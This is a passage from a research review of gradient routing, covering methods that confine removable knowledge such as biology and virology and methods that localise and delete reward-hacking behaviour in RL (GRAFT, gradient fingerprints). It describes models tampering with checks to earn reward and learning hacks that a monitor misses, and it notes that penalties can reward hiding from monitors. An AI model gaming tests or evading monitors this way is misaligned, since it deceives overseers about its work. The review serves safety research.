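For their main test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia and tried to confine what it learned about biology, which made up 3.7 per cent of the text. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for this knowledge. Wikipedia's topic classifier supplied one label per article, so an article on medicine could contain much unlabelled biology. They compared their method with a weak filter, which removed the biology articles,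 and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

They expressed losses as a compute penalty, the share of the training computation that an ordinary model could skip and still reach the same loss. A penalty of 99 per cent on biology means that an ordinary model would reach the same loss on biology after 1 per cent of the computation. The penalty should be high for biology and low for everything else.

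| Method | General knowledge | Related sciences | Biology | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Gradient Masking | 5% | 38% | 99% | 92 million |
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% | 95–96% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% | 95–96% | 92 million |
| RMU | – | – | – | 13 million |

The paper reports the penalty for general knowledge as 5 per cent in some places and 6 per cent in others. The filtered models have negative penalties because they used the computation saved on biology to train on more general text. Masking removed slightly more biology than either filter and did less harm to the related sciences than the strict filter. The original form of gradient routing did much worse on this task. Its final losses were roughly the same as those the weakly filtered model had reached a fifth of the way through training.

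For the last column, the researchers fine-tuned each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of an ordinary model. The model treated with RMU, a method meant to remove knowledge after training, reached that loss after 13 million biology tokens. The model trained with masked gradients needed 92 million, about two-thirds of the roughly 137 million biology tokens in the original training data.

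Filtering was about as resistant, though, so masking has no clear advantage over leaving the data out of training. Some of the removal was also shallow. Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with a weakly filtered one that was equally good at general knowledge. The masked model's biology loss fell faster at first, and then the two followed the same course. An attacker can also put the missing information into the prompt instead of retraining the model. The researchers expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as filtering is.

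Such a clean removal can also mean that there was little to remove. The standard version of the model already had a compute penalty of 85 per cent on biology before the deletion, because the reserved part was so small and the masking so strict that the model had never learned much biology. With a larger reserved part and looser masks, the penalty was 30 per cent before deletion and 88 per cent after. This version stored a substantial amount of biology in a removable form, though it also let biology text update the embeddings and some of the weights that remain after deletion. Its result is more relevant for someone who wants two models from one training run, one with the knowledge and one without.

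All these figures are based on the loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. The loss could rise because a model fails badly at a few rare terms, even if it still knows the subject. Shilov and colleagues checked for this and found that the loss on biology had risen across many words. A model that predicts text poorly might also still be able to answer a dangerous question. They could not check this, because their models were too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous knowledge.

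### Several removable modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several subjects at once. A developer could then give a vaccine laboratory a model that knows virology and give everyone else the same model without that part. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), places one small MLP per subject beside the ordinary MLP in each layer:

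layer output = core output + outputs of the modules that are switched on

The core consists of the ordinary MLPs and everything else the subjects share, including the attention layers. GRAM has no router. In the main tests, training followed two rules:

- On text about a subject, the core and that subject's module run. The module always learns from the text, and the core learns from it with a probability of 0.5.
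- On general text, the core runs and learns. With a probability of 0.2, one randomly chosen module runs and learns as well, so that the core works both with and without modules.

The separation is deliberately incomplete, because the core learns from about half of the text on every subject. The first probability controls a trade-off. In tests on children's stories, raising it from 0 to 1 improved performance on topics whose module was switched on, but also on topics whose module was switched off.

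Roland and colleagues measure performance with a compute ratio. If an ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps, and a GRAM model's loss on virology matches the ordinary model's loss at step 6,000, the GRAM model's ratio for virology is 0.6. A model should score at least 1 on the subjects it is meant to keep and as low as possible on those it is meant to lack.

Their first test used a model with 26 million parameters and stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. They compared it with five separate models trained on filtered data. One was trained on the general stories alone, and the other four each added the stories on one of those four topics. They also tried adapters, DEMix, and an unlearning method called MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text. The last column shows the ratio for removed topics after fine-tuning on a small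 sample of stories on those topics.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

One GRAM model came very close to the five filtered ones, even though its core had learned from about 30 per cent of the text on the removed topics and the filtered models had learned from none of it. Absorption may be the reason, since the module was running whenever the core learned from such text and had already reduced the error. The ratios of 0.77 and 0.78 also show how little one can remove when subjects overlap. A model that has never read a story about aliens can still predict most of one from what it learned from other children's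 stories.

Roland and colleagues attribute DEMix's poor results to its lack of a shared core, which forces each expert to learn basic language from its own data. This makes sense for the four topic experts, which had little data. It doesn't explain why DEMix also did badly on general stories, whose expert had most of the data, so their version of DEMix may not have been well tuned.

A more realistic test used a model with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM again performed about as well as the separately filtered models. Training five filtered models takes five times as much computation as training one GRAM model.

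Adapters did about equally well here. To make them, the researchers trained a model on general text alone, froze it, and then trained one adapter per subject. So when the labels are complete, getting separate parts doesn't require gradient routing throughout training. But when several subjects were switched on together, GRAM modules kept working while the adapters generally interfered with one another, and Roland and colleagues do not know why.

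### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the training data in proportion. They tested models meant to keep general knowledge and virology and lack the other three subjects. GRAM's results were close to those of the filtered models at every size. With both methods, the ratio for the missing subjects fell as the models grew. The researchers suspect that small models mostly learn general features of language, which help with every subject, while larger ones also learn specialised knowledge that a model can get only from specialised text. If so, tests on small models underestimate how much one can remove from a large one.

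The results at the largest size, 5 billion parameters, need some caution because there was only one run at each size from 2 billion up, and GRAM did better on virology at 5 billion than the trend predicted. Roland and colleagues trace this to a change in how they combined batches. Up to 2 billion parameters, each update of GRAM used batches of a single kind. At 5 billion, an update could combine several kinds, with each module learning only from the batches meant for it. They had shown GRAM extra text on each subject to make up for a weakness of the old procedure, and did not reduce the amount when they changed the procedure. In a check at 200 million parameters, the new procedure alone raised GRAM's ratio on the subjects it was meant to keep from 0.75 to 1.11, so how batches are combined can matter more than the choice between GRAM and filtering.

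The test of whether removal lasts was also fairly mild. The researchers fine-tuned models of every size on about half a million tokens per missing subject. That was about a fifth of what the training data contained on each subject for the 50-million-parameter model, roughly 1.3 per cent (of 40 million tokens) for the 800-million-parameter model, and only about 0.2 per cent for the 5-billion-parameter model. Larger models therefore faced a weaker attack relative to what they lacked, which is at least part of why resistance grew with size. The Wikipedia models needed 85 to 92 million tokens to relearn biology completely, so a test with half a million is weak evidence of how removal would hold up against a determined attacker with a large collection of papers. Roland and colleagues say their budget represents a limited adversary, and they expect that more data would partly restore a missing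 subject even in filtered models.

### Do unlabelled examples end up in the right part?

All these methods require the developer to decide before training what should be removable. If a danger becomes apparent only later, there is no module for it. They also need accurate labels, which are hard to produce for billions of documents. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that finds 98 per cent of documents on hazardous biology, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flags are hazardous. Using it as a filter would remove more than 8 per cent of the training data. A less sensitive classifier would discard less of the useful text but miss more of the dangerous text. The case for gradient routing over filtering therefore depends largely on absorption.

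The most direct comparison comes from Roland and colleagues, who removed half the labels when training a 400-million-parameter model. On unlabelled text, GRAM ran and trained the core and all the modules together. The filtered model and the adapters had to treat unlabelled text as general. With all modules off, GRAM's ratio for the missing subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both other methods. Its ratio for general text was 0.96, slightly below the filtered model's 0.99. GRAM needed smaller modules and a smaller core to do well in this setting.

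Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge escapes into the rest of the network. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish and tried to confine the Spanish. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, which came to 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved part, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens:

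leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 = 0.7 per cent

For filtering, leakage is 100 per cent by definition, because everything the filter misses trains the whole model. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. The leakage figure may be too low, however, because the researchers left out a correction they used in their other tests, which adjusts the loss for models that merely assign very low probabilities to the unwanted words. Spanish and English also share few words, so they are easier to separate than biology and medicine.

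To see which parts of the network unlabelled text would change, Shilov and colleagues took a bilingual model trained with perfect labels, ran new texts through it without masks, and measured the gradients relative to the size of the weights. Spanish text produced larger relative gradients in the reserved part than in the rest of the network, and the reserved part received much larger gradients from Spanish than from English. This supports the first two steps of absorption. In the third step, the rest of the network should learn little from Spanish, but its gradients from Spanish were almost as large as those from English. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of these gradients may matter more than their size. A large update could, for instance, adjust general grammar without storing any Spanish.

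Roland and colleagues also name absorption as the likely reason for GRAM's advantage, but say that no one has investigated it directly in their setting. One test would be to switch off the modules for unlabelled text. If absorption is what protects the core, the core should then learn the missing subjects about as well as the model trained on imperfectly filtered data does.

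## Can a bad habit learned from rewards be confined and removed?

Developers can label a document as virology before training on it, but in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts, and nobody knows in advance what it will try. It may find ways to earn the reward without doing what the developers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model that writes code may produce a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes this as a failure of specification, in which the reward is an imperfect measure of what the developers want and training can reinforce behaviour that exploits the difference.

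### Why a penalty can favour undetected hacks

One remedy is to have a monitor, such as a second language model or a keyword search, check every attempt, and to subtract a penalty when it detects a hack. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem: an honest wrong answer, an honest right answer, a hack that the monitor detects and a hack that it misses. Before any penalty, the wrong answer earns 0 and the others earn 1. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common way to train language models on rewards, subtracts the group's average reward, here 0.75, from each reward. Ignoring a rescaling step, the wrong answer gets a push of −0.75 and each of the others gets +0.25.

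With a penalty of 2, the detected hack earns −1 and the average falls to 0.25. This triples the push towards the undetected hack, to +0.75, but it also triples the push towards the honest right answer. The outcome therefore depends on which of the two the model finds more easily. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* cites earlier work in which such training led to honesty in some cases and to hiding from the monitor in others.

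### Two experts in a small grid

Cloud and colleagues used gradient routing on a toy version of this problem. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid, and the episode ends when it reaches either a diamond or a ghost. The researchers want it to reach the diamond. They can tell which one it reached only if that square was under oversight, but the agent can always see which squares are under oversight. It can therefore learn to behave well only where there is oversight.

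The agent's network has a gate that blends two experts, weighting the diamond expert by *g* and the ghost expert by 1 − *g*. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching either the diamond square or the ghost square. When the researchers know which square the agent reached, only the matching expert learns from the episode, and the gate learns to select that expert. All other episodes update the whole network as usual. After training, the researchers set *g* to 1, which switches off the ghost expert.

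When each square was under oversight 5 per cent of the time, this agent did about as well as agents trained by two other methods with six times as much oversight. One of those methods subtracted a point for ending on an observed ghost and added a point for ending on any other square. Its agent learned to avoid observed ghosts and to walk to unobserved ones that were closer than the diamond. The other method discarded every episode with an unknown ending. The remaining episodes were not a random sample, so below 40 per cent oversight its agent never learned to take the shortest path to the diamond, however long it trained.

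The routed agent still walked over a ghost that lay on its shortest path to the diamond. It also needed the learned gate, because with *g* fixed at 0.5 the experts began to specialise but on average lost their specialisation later. The learned gate probably extends the separation to unlabelled episodes, since an expert with a low gate weight receives little of the correction.

Cloud and colleagues distinguish a capability, such as working out the shortest path to a square, from a disposition to use it in a particular way, and they expect dispositions to be easier to confine. Reward hacking is closer to a disposition, because a model needs many of the same skills to cheat a test as to write good code. But after a disposition is removed, the rest of the network may have to handle situations it never handled during training, and further training to repair the network could bring the disposition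 back.

### How GRAFT uses a monitor

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, apply the idea to language models. Their method, GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), freezes a pretrained model and adds two adapters of equal size to every MLP layer:

layer output = original MLP + retain adapter + forget adapter

The retain adapter is meant to learn the task and the forget adapter the hacks. Training repeats four steps:

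1. With both adapters on, the model attempts tasks and earns the ordinary reward, even for hacks.
2. The monitor flags the attempts in which it detects a hack. Their reward stays the same.
3. Unflagged attempts update both adapters. Flagged attempts update only the forget adapter, with twice the usual strength.
4. With the forget adapter off, the model attempts tasks in an "anchor" environment, which is similar but has no loopholes. These attempts update only the retain adapter.

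At the end, the developers delete the forget adapter. The anchor updates prepare the retain adapter to work without it. The doubling in step 3 makes up for the missing update to the retain adapter. Without the doubling, the model would learn detected hacks more slowly than undetected ones, and the monitor would act as a penalty.

For the four attempts above, GRAFT compares each reward with 0.67, the average of the three unflagged rewards. This makes the pushes on the retain adapter add up to zero.

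| Attempt | Push with a penalty of 2 | GRAFT: push on the retain adapter | GRAFT: push on the forget adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, wrong | −0.25 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Honest, right | +0.75 | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| Detected hack | −1.25 | 0 | +0.67 |
| Undetected hack | +0.75 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

GRAFT removes the extra incentive to hide, but an undetected hack still updates the retain adapter as strongly as an honest correct answer does. So the routing rule alone doesn't guarantee that undetected hacks stay out of the retain adapter, which is the part developers keep.

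### An arithmetic game with a loophole

The main experiment trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on a number puzzle. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target and return the code that checked its answer, so it could earn the reward by tampering with the check or the problem. Before this training, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned the model on data that left it hacking in 4.7 per cent of attempts, so that hacking would emerge consistently. The monitor detected every hack of one kind and none of the others.

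| Model | Attempts with a hack |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.7% |
| Trained with a penalty | about 26% |
| GRAFT without routing, one adapter deleted | about 22% |
| GRAFT before deleting the forget adapter | up to 38% |
| GRAFT after deleting it | 1.6% |

The model trained with a penalty stopped using the detectable hack but learned another that the monitor missed, so a developer who relied on the monitor would have judged the model free of hacks. The version without routing had the same two adapters, but every attempt updated both, so deleting half of the new weights does not by itself remove the habit.

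On puzzles without a loophole, the GRAFT model solved roughly 16 percentage points more than the starting model. (An appendix gives a 19-point gain in task score, from 60.2 to 79.2 per cent.) The version without routing improved about as much, so routing explains why the GRAFT model didn't hack but not why its arithmetic got better.

When only half of the prompts allowed hacking, a simpler method called inoculation prompting worked as well as GRAFT. During training, inoculation prompting adds an instruction that permits or requests the hack, and it leaves the instruction out afterwards. The 8B experiment is also a limited test of removal, because hacks that the monitor could not detect never became common during GRAFT training.

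The forget adapter learned something broader than the one hack. On programming problems modified to allow hacking, the model with both adapters hacked in 39.6 per cent of cases, mostly in a way that the number puzzle did not allow. The starting model hacked in 11.5 per cent of cases, and the model without the forget adapter in 9.9 per cent. But the increase depended on how closely the prompts resembled those used in training. On four of five variants with less similar prompts, the model with both adapters hacked about as often as the starting model.

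### Six small tasks with undetected hacks

Ward and colleagues tested the removal of undetected hacks more directly in six toy environments. They trained a 135-million-parameter model on tasks such as sorting numbers or answering simple questions. On half of the prompts, the model could earn extra reward in an unintended way, for instance by padding its answer with certain words, only some of which the monitor detected.

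Models trained by penalising or discarding the flagged attempts hacked almost only in ways that went undetected. With both adapters on, the GRAFT models used both detectable and undetectable hacks, and deleting the forget adapter greatly reduced both. On average, the GRAFT models then hacked less than models trained by any other method and still did better at the tasks than the starting model. GRAFT also led to less hacking than penalties when the monitor flagged only a tenth of the hacks it could in principle detect, though it often reduced task performance somewhat.

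In these tests GRAFT did include a penalty, because the researchers had no suitable loophole-free environment for such a small model. They drew the anchor attempts, a fifth of the total, from the same tasks and penalized flagged hacks in them. Without anchor updates, task performance fell almost to zero in two environments and below the starting model's in a third environment. Leaving them out made no significant difference in the 8B experiment.

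The researchers chose environments and monitors for which penalties would fail, though they did not tune these to favour GRAFT. The results therefore do not show how often penalties fail in practice. The monitors also followed simple rules, whereas developers might well use a language model, whose mistakes are harder to predict.

### Learning from another model's transcripts

In the largest test, which involved no rewards, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on transcripts of other models working through programming tasks over many turns. Half of the transcripts contained hacks, and the researchers labelled a random fifth of those. Labelled transcripts updated only the forget adapter, while nearly all the rest updated both adapters. A random 1 per cent of the unlabelled transcripts served as anchors, even though some contained hacks.

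They then tested the model on 99 new tasks, once with an instruction to look for hacks and once without. With the instruction, the GRAFT model never hacked. The untrained model and a model trained only on honest transcripts each hacked in roughly 30 per cent of tasks, and GRAFT without routing hacked in roughly 80 per cent. GRAFT solved as many tasks honestly as the model trained on perfectly filtered data. Without the instruction, most models hacked in fewer than about 5 per cent of tasks, and GRAFT without routing solved more tasks than GRAFT.

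Each method had a single training run. Zero hacks in 99 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent for this model, and a second run could turn out differently. The researchers note that ignoring an instruction to hack means disobeying the user, which may not be desirable. They present the result only as evidence that GRAFT can weaken a tendency. The labels also made this test easier than the others, because a random sample of hacks does not systematically miss any kind of hack.

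### Why undetected hacks might stay out of the retain adapter

One of three explanations Ward and colleagues propose is that the model seldom tries undetected hacks because it already earns the reward with detected ones. If nearly every attempt in a group earns a reward of 1 through a detected hack, an undetected hack that also earns 1 scores about the group average, so training barely reinforces it. This fits the 8B experiment, but it can't explain the results in the toy environments in which undetected hacks continued throughout training, or in the 32B test, where the transcripts were fixed.

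Another explanation, called inoculation, is that each undetected hack causes a smaller update. A policy gradient raises the score of a chosen action less if the action was already likely. If the forget adapter has raised the probability of an undetected hack from 0.1 to 0.9, the slope falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and the retain adapter learns much less from the hack. In the 32B test, GRAFT outperformed a method that first trains a forget adapter on the labelled hacks, then freezes it while the retain adapter learns. A fixed adapter that makes hacks likely is therefore probably not the whole explanation.

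The remaining explanation is absorption, which Ward and colleagues define more narrowly than Cloud and colleagues did in their earlier work on gradient routing. In the narrower definition, the forget adapter takes a larger share of each update because it already contains features related to hacking. In the original definition, those features reduce the error that the rest of the network has to correct, which is close to what Ward and colleagues call inoculation. Evidence for absorption in the original sense therefore doesn't automatically support the narrower version.

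Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak. The GRAFT paper mentions, without detailed results, exploratory tests in the toy environments that found no strong difference in gradient size between the two adapters. Shilov and colleagues did report such a difference for their bilingual model. No experiment has yet established that the forget adapter absorbs undetected hacks.

### When GRAFT fails

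Deleting the forget adapter can remove useful learning, because an honest success updates both adapters and part of the skill may end up in the deleted one. Models trained with GRAFT often did worse at the task than models trained with a penalty. A false alarm would do more damage, because an honest attempt that the monitor flags updates only the forget adapter. The experiments varied how many hacks the monitor missed but did not vary how often it flagged honest work.

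Undetected hacks can also survive the deletion if they have too little in common with the detected ones. In the addition task, swapping which hacks the monitor could detect left the final model hacking about 60 per cent of the time. The same kind of swap made little difference in two other tasks, where the monitor still detected a substantial share of the hacks.

GRAFT can also leave training with no honest attempts to reinforce. This happened in one version of the sorting task, where the model could not tell which prompts allowed hacking and attempted the hack on all of them. A penalty worked slightly better there, because it made honest sorting worthwhile on more prompts. Developers can combine the two approaches, using one monitor to set penalties and another to route updates.

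### Separating updates without labels

A 2026 blog post, which Ward and colleagues mention as concurrent work, describes an attempt to do without a monitor. The experimenter took a small set of paired examples, one honest and one hacked in each pair, and averaged the differences between the model's activations on the two. The resulting direction was too imprecise to sort the model's own attempts into hacks and honest solutions, so the experimenter used it to set the initial weights of two LoRA adapters, one pointing towards hacking and the other away from it. Every attempt then updated both adapters.

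With both adapters on, the model hacked in 52.9 per cent of cases. Resetting the hacking adapter to its initial state lowered this to 19.5 per cent. After the reset, the model solved only about 17 per cent of the problems.

A control casts doubt on the explanation that the initial direction determined where hacking went. If it had, swapping the two adapters' directions should have left most of the hacking in the adapter that remained. Instead, the final model hacked in about 22 per cent of cases, little more than before. Resetting either adapter may just undo part of the training. Using LoRA may also have made the behaviours harder to separate. Two LoRA adapters add their changes to the same matrix, and if each could change the matrix freely, both would receive identical gradients from every example. Ward and colleagues found that LoRA adapters separated behaviours less well than their MLP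 adapters, which have their own hidden units.

### Detecting a hack from its update

The gradient can also help to detect hacks that look honest on the page. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, compute how the model's weights would change if it trained on a given answer and its written reasoning. They do this in four steps:

1. Pick the five layers that change the model's internal representation most, and attach small adapters to them.
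2. Compute the adapters' gradient for each answer.
3. Compress the gradient with a fixed random projection and scale it to length 1. The result is the answer's fingerprint.
4. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters, and inspect the 16 most typical answers in each to decide which cluster contains the hacks.

In the mathematics and programming tests, the prompts contained a disguised hint that gave the right answer. The researchers counted an answer as a hack if it was correct with this hint but wrong when they replaced the hint with a false one. On the programming tasks, fingerprints reached an F1 score of around 80 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent for a method that cuts the reasoning short to see whether the model can already answer, and about 10 per cent for a language model that read the reasoning. The comparison slightly favoured fingerprints, because the other two methods did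 not use any inspected examples.

Wang and colleagues then used the methods to choose training data. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking took over, collected the model's correct answers, filtered out suspected hacks and fine-tuned on the rest. The table gives a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the real task.

| Training | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Without hints | 48.4% | 36.5% |
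| With hints, no intervention | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| With hints, stopped early | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Then fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Then fine-tuned on answers chosen by cutting the reasoning short | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| Then fine-tuned on answers chosen by fingerprint | 37.1% | 23.3% |

Fingerprints recovered part of the lost ability, but in mathematics they beat the rival method by only about two points. They also do not locate the habit, because the random projection mixes the gradients of all the adapter weights. Similar fingerprints show that two answers would change the model in similar ways, but not which part they would change.

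GRAFT's monitor could in principle use fingerprints to identify hacks, though neither study tried this. One obstacle is that the clustering becomes less accurate once more than about 90 per cent of answers are hacks. Hacks still earn full reward during GRAFT training, so a model could reach that point while the monitor is still needed.
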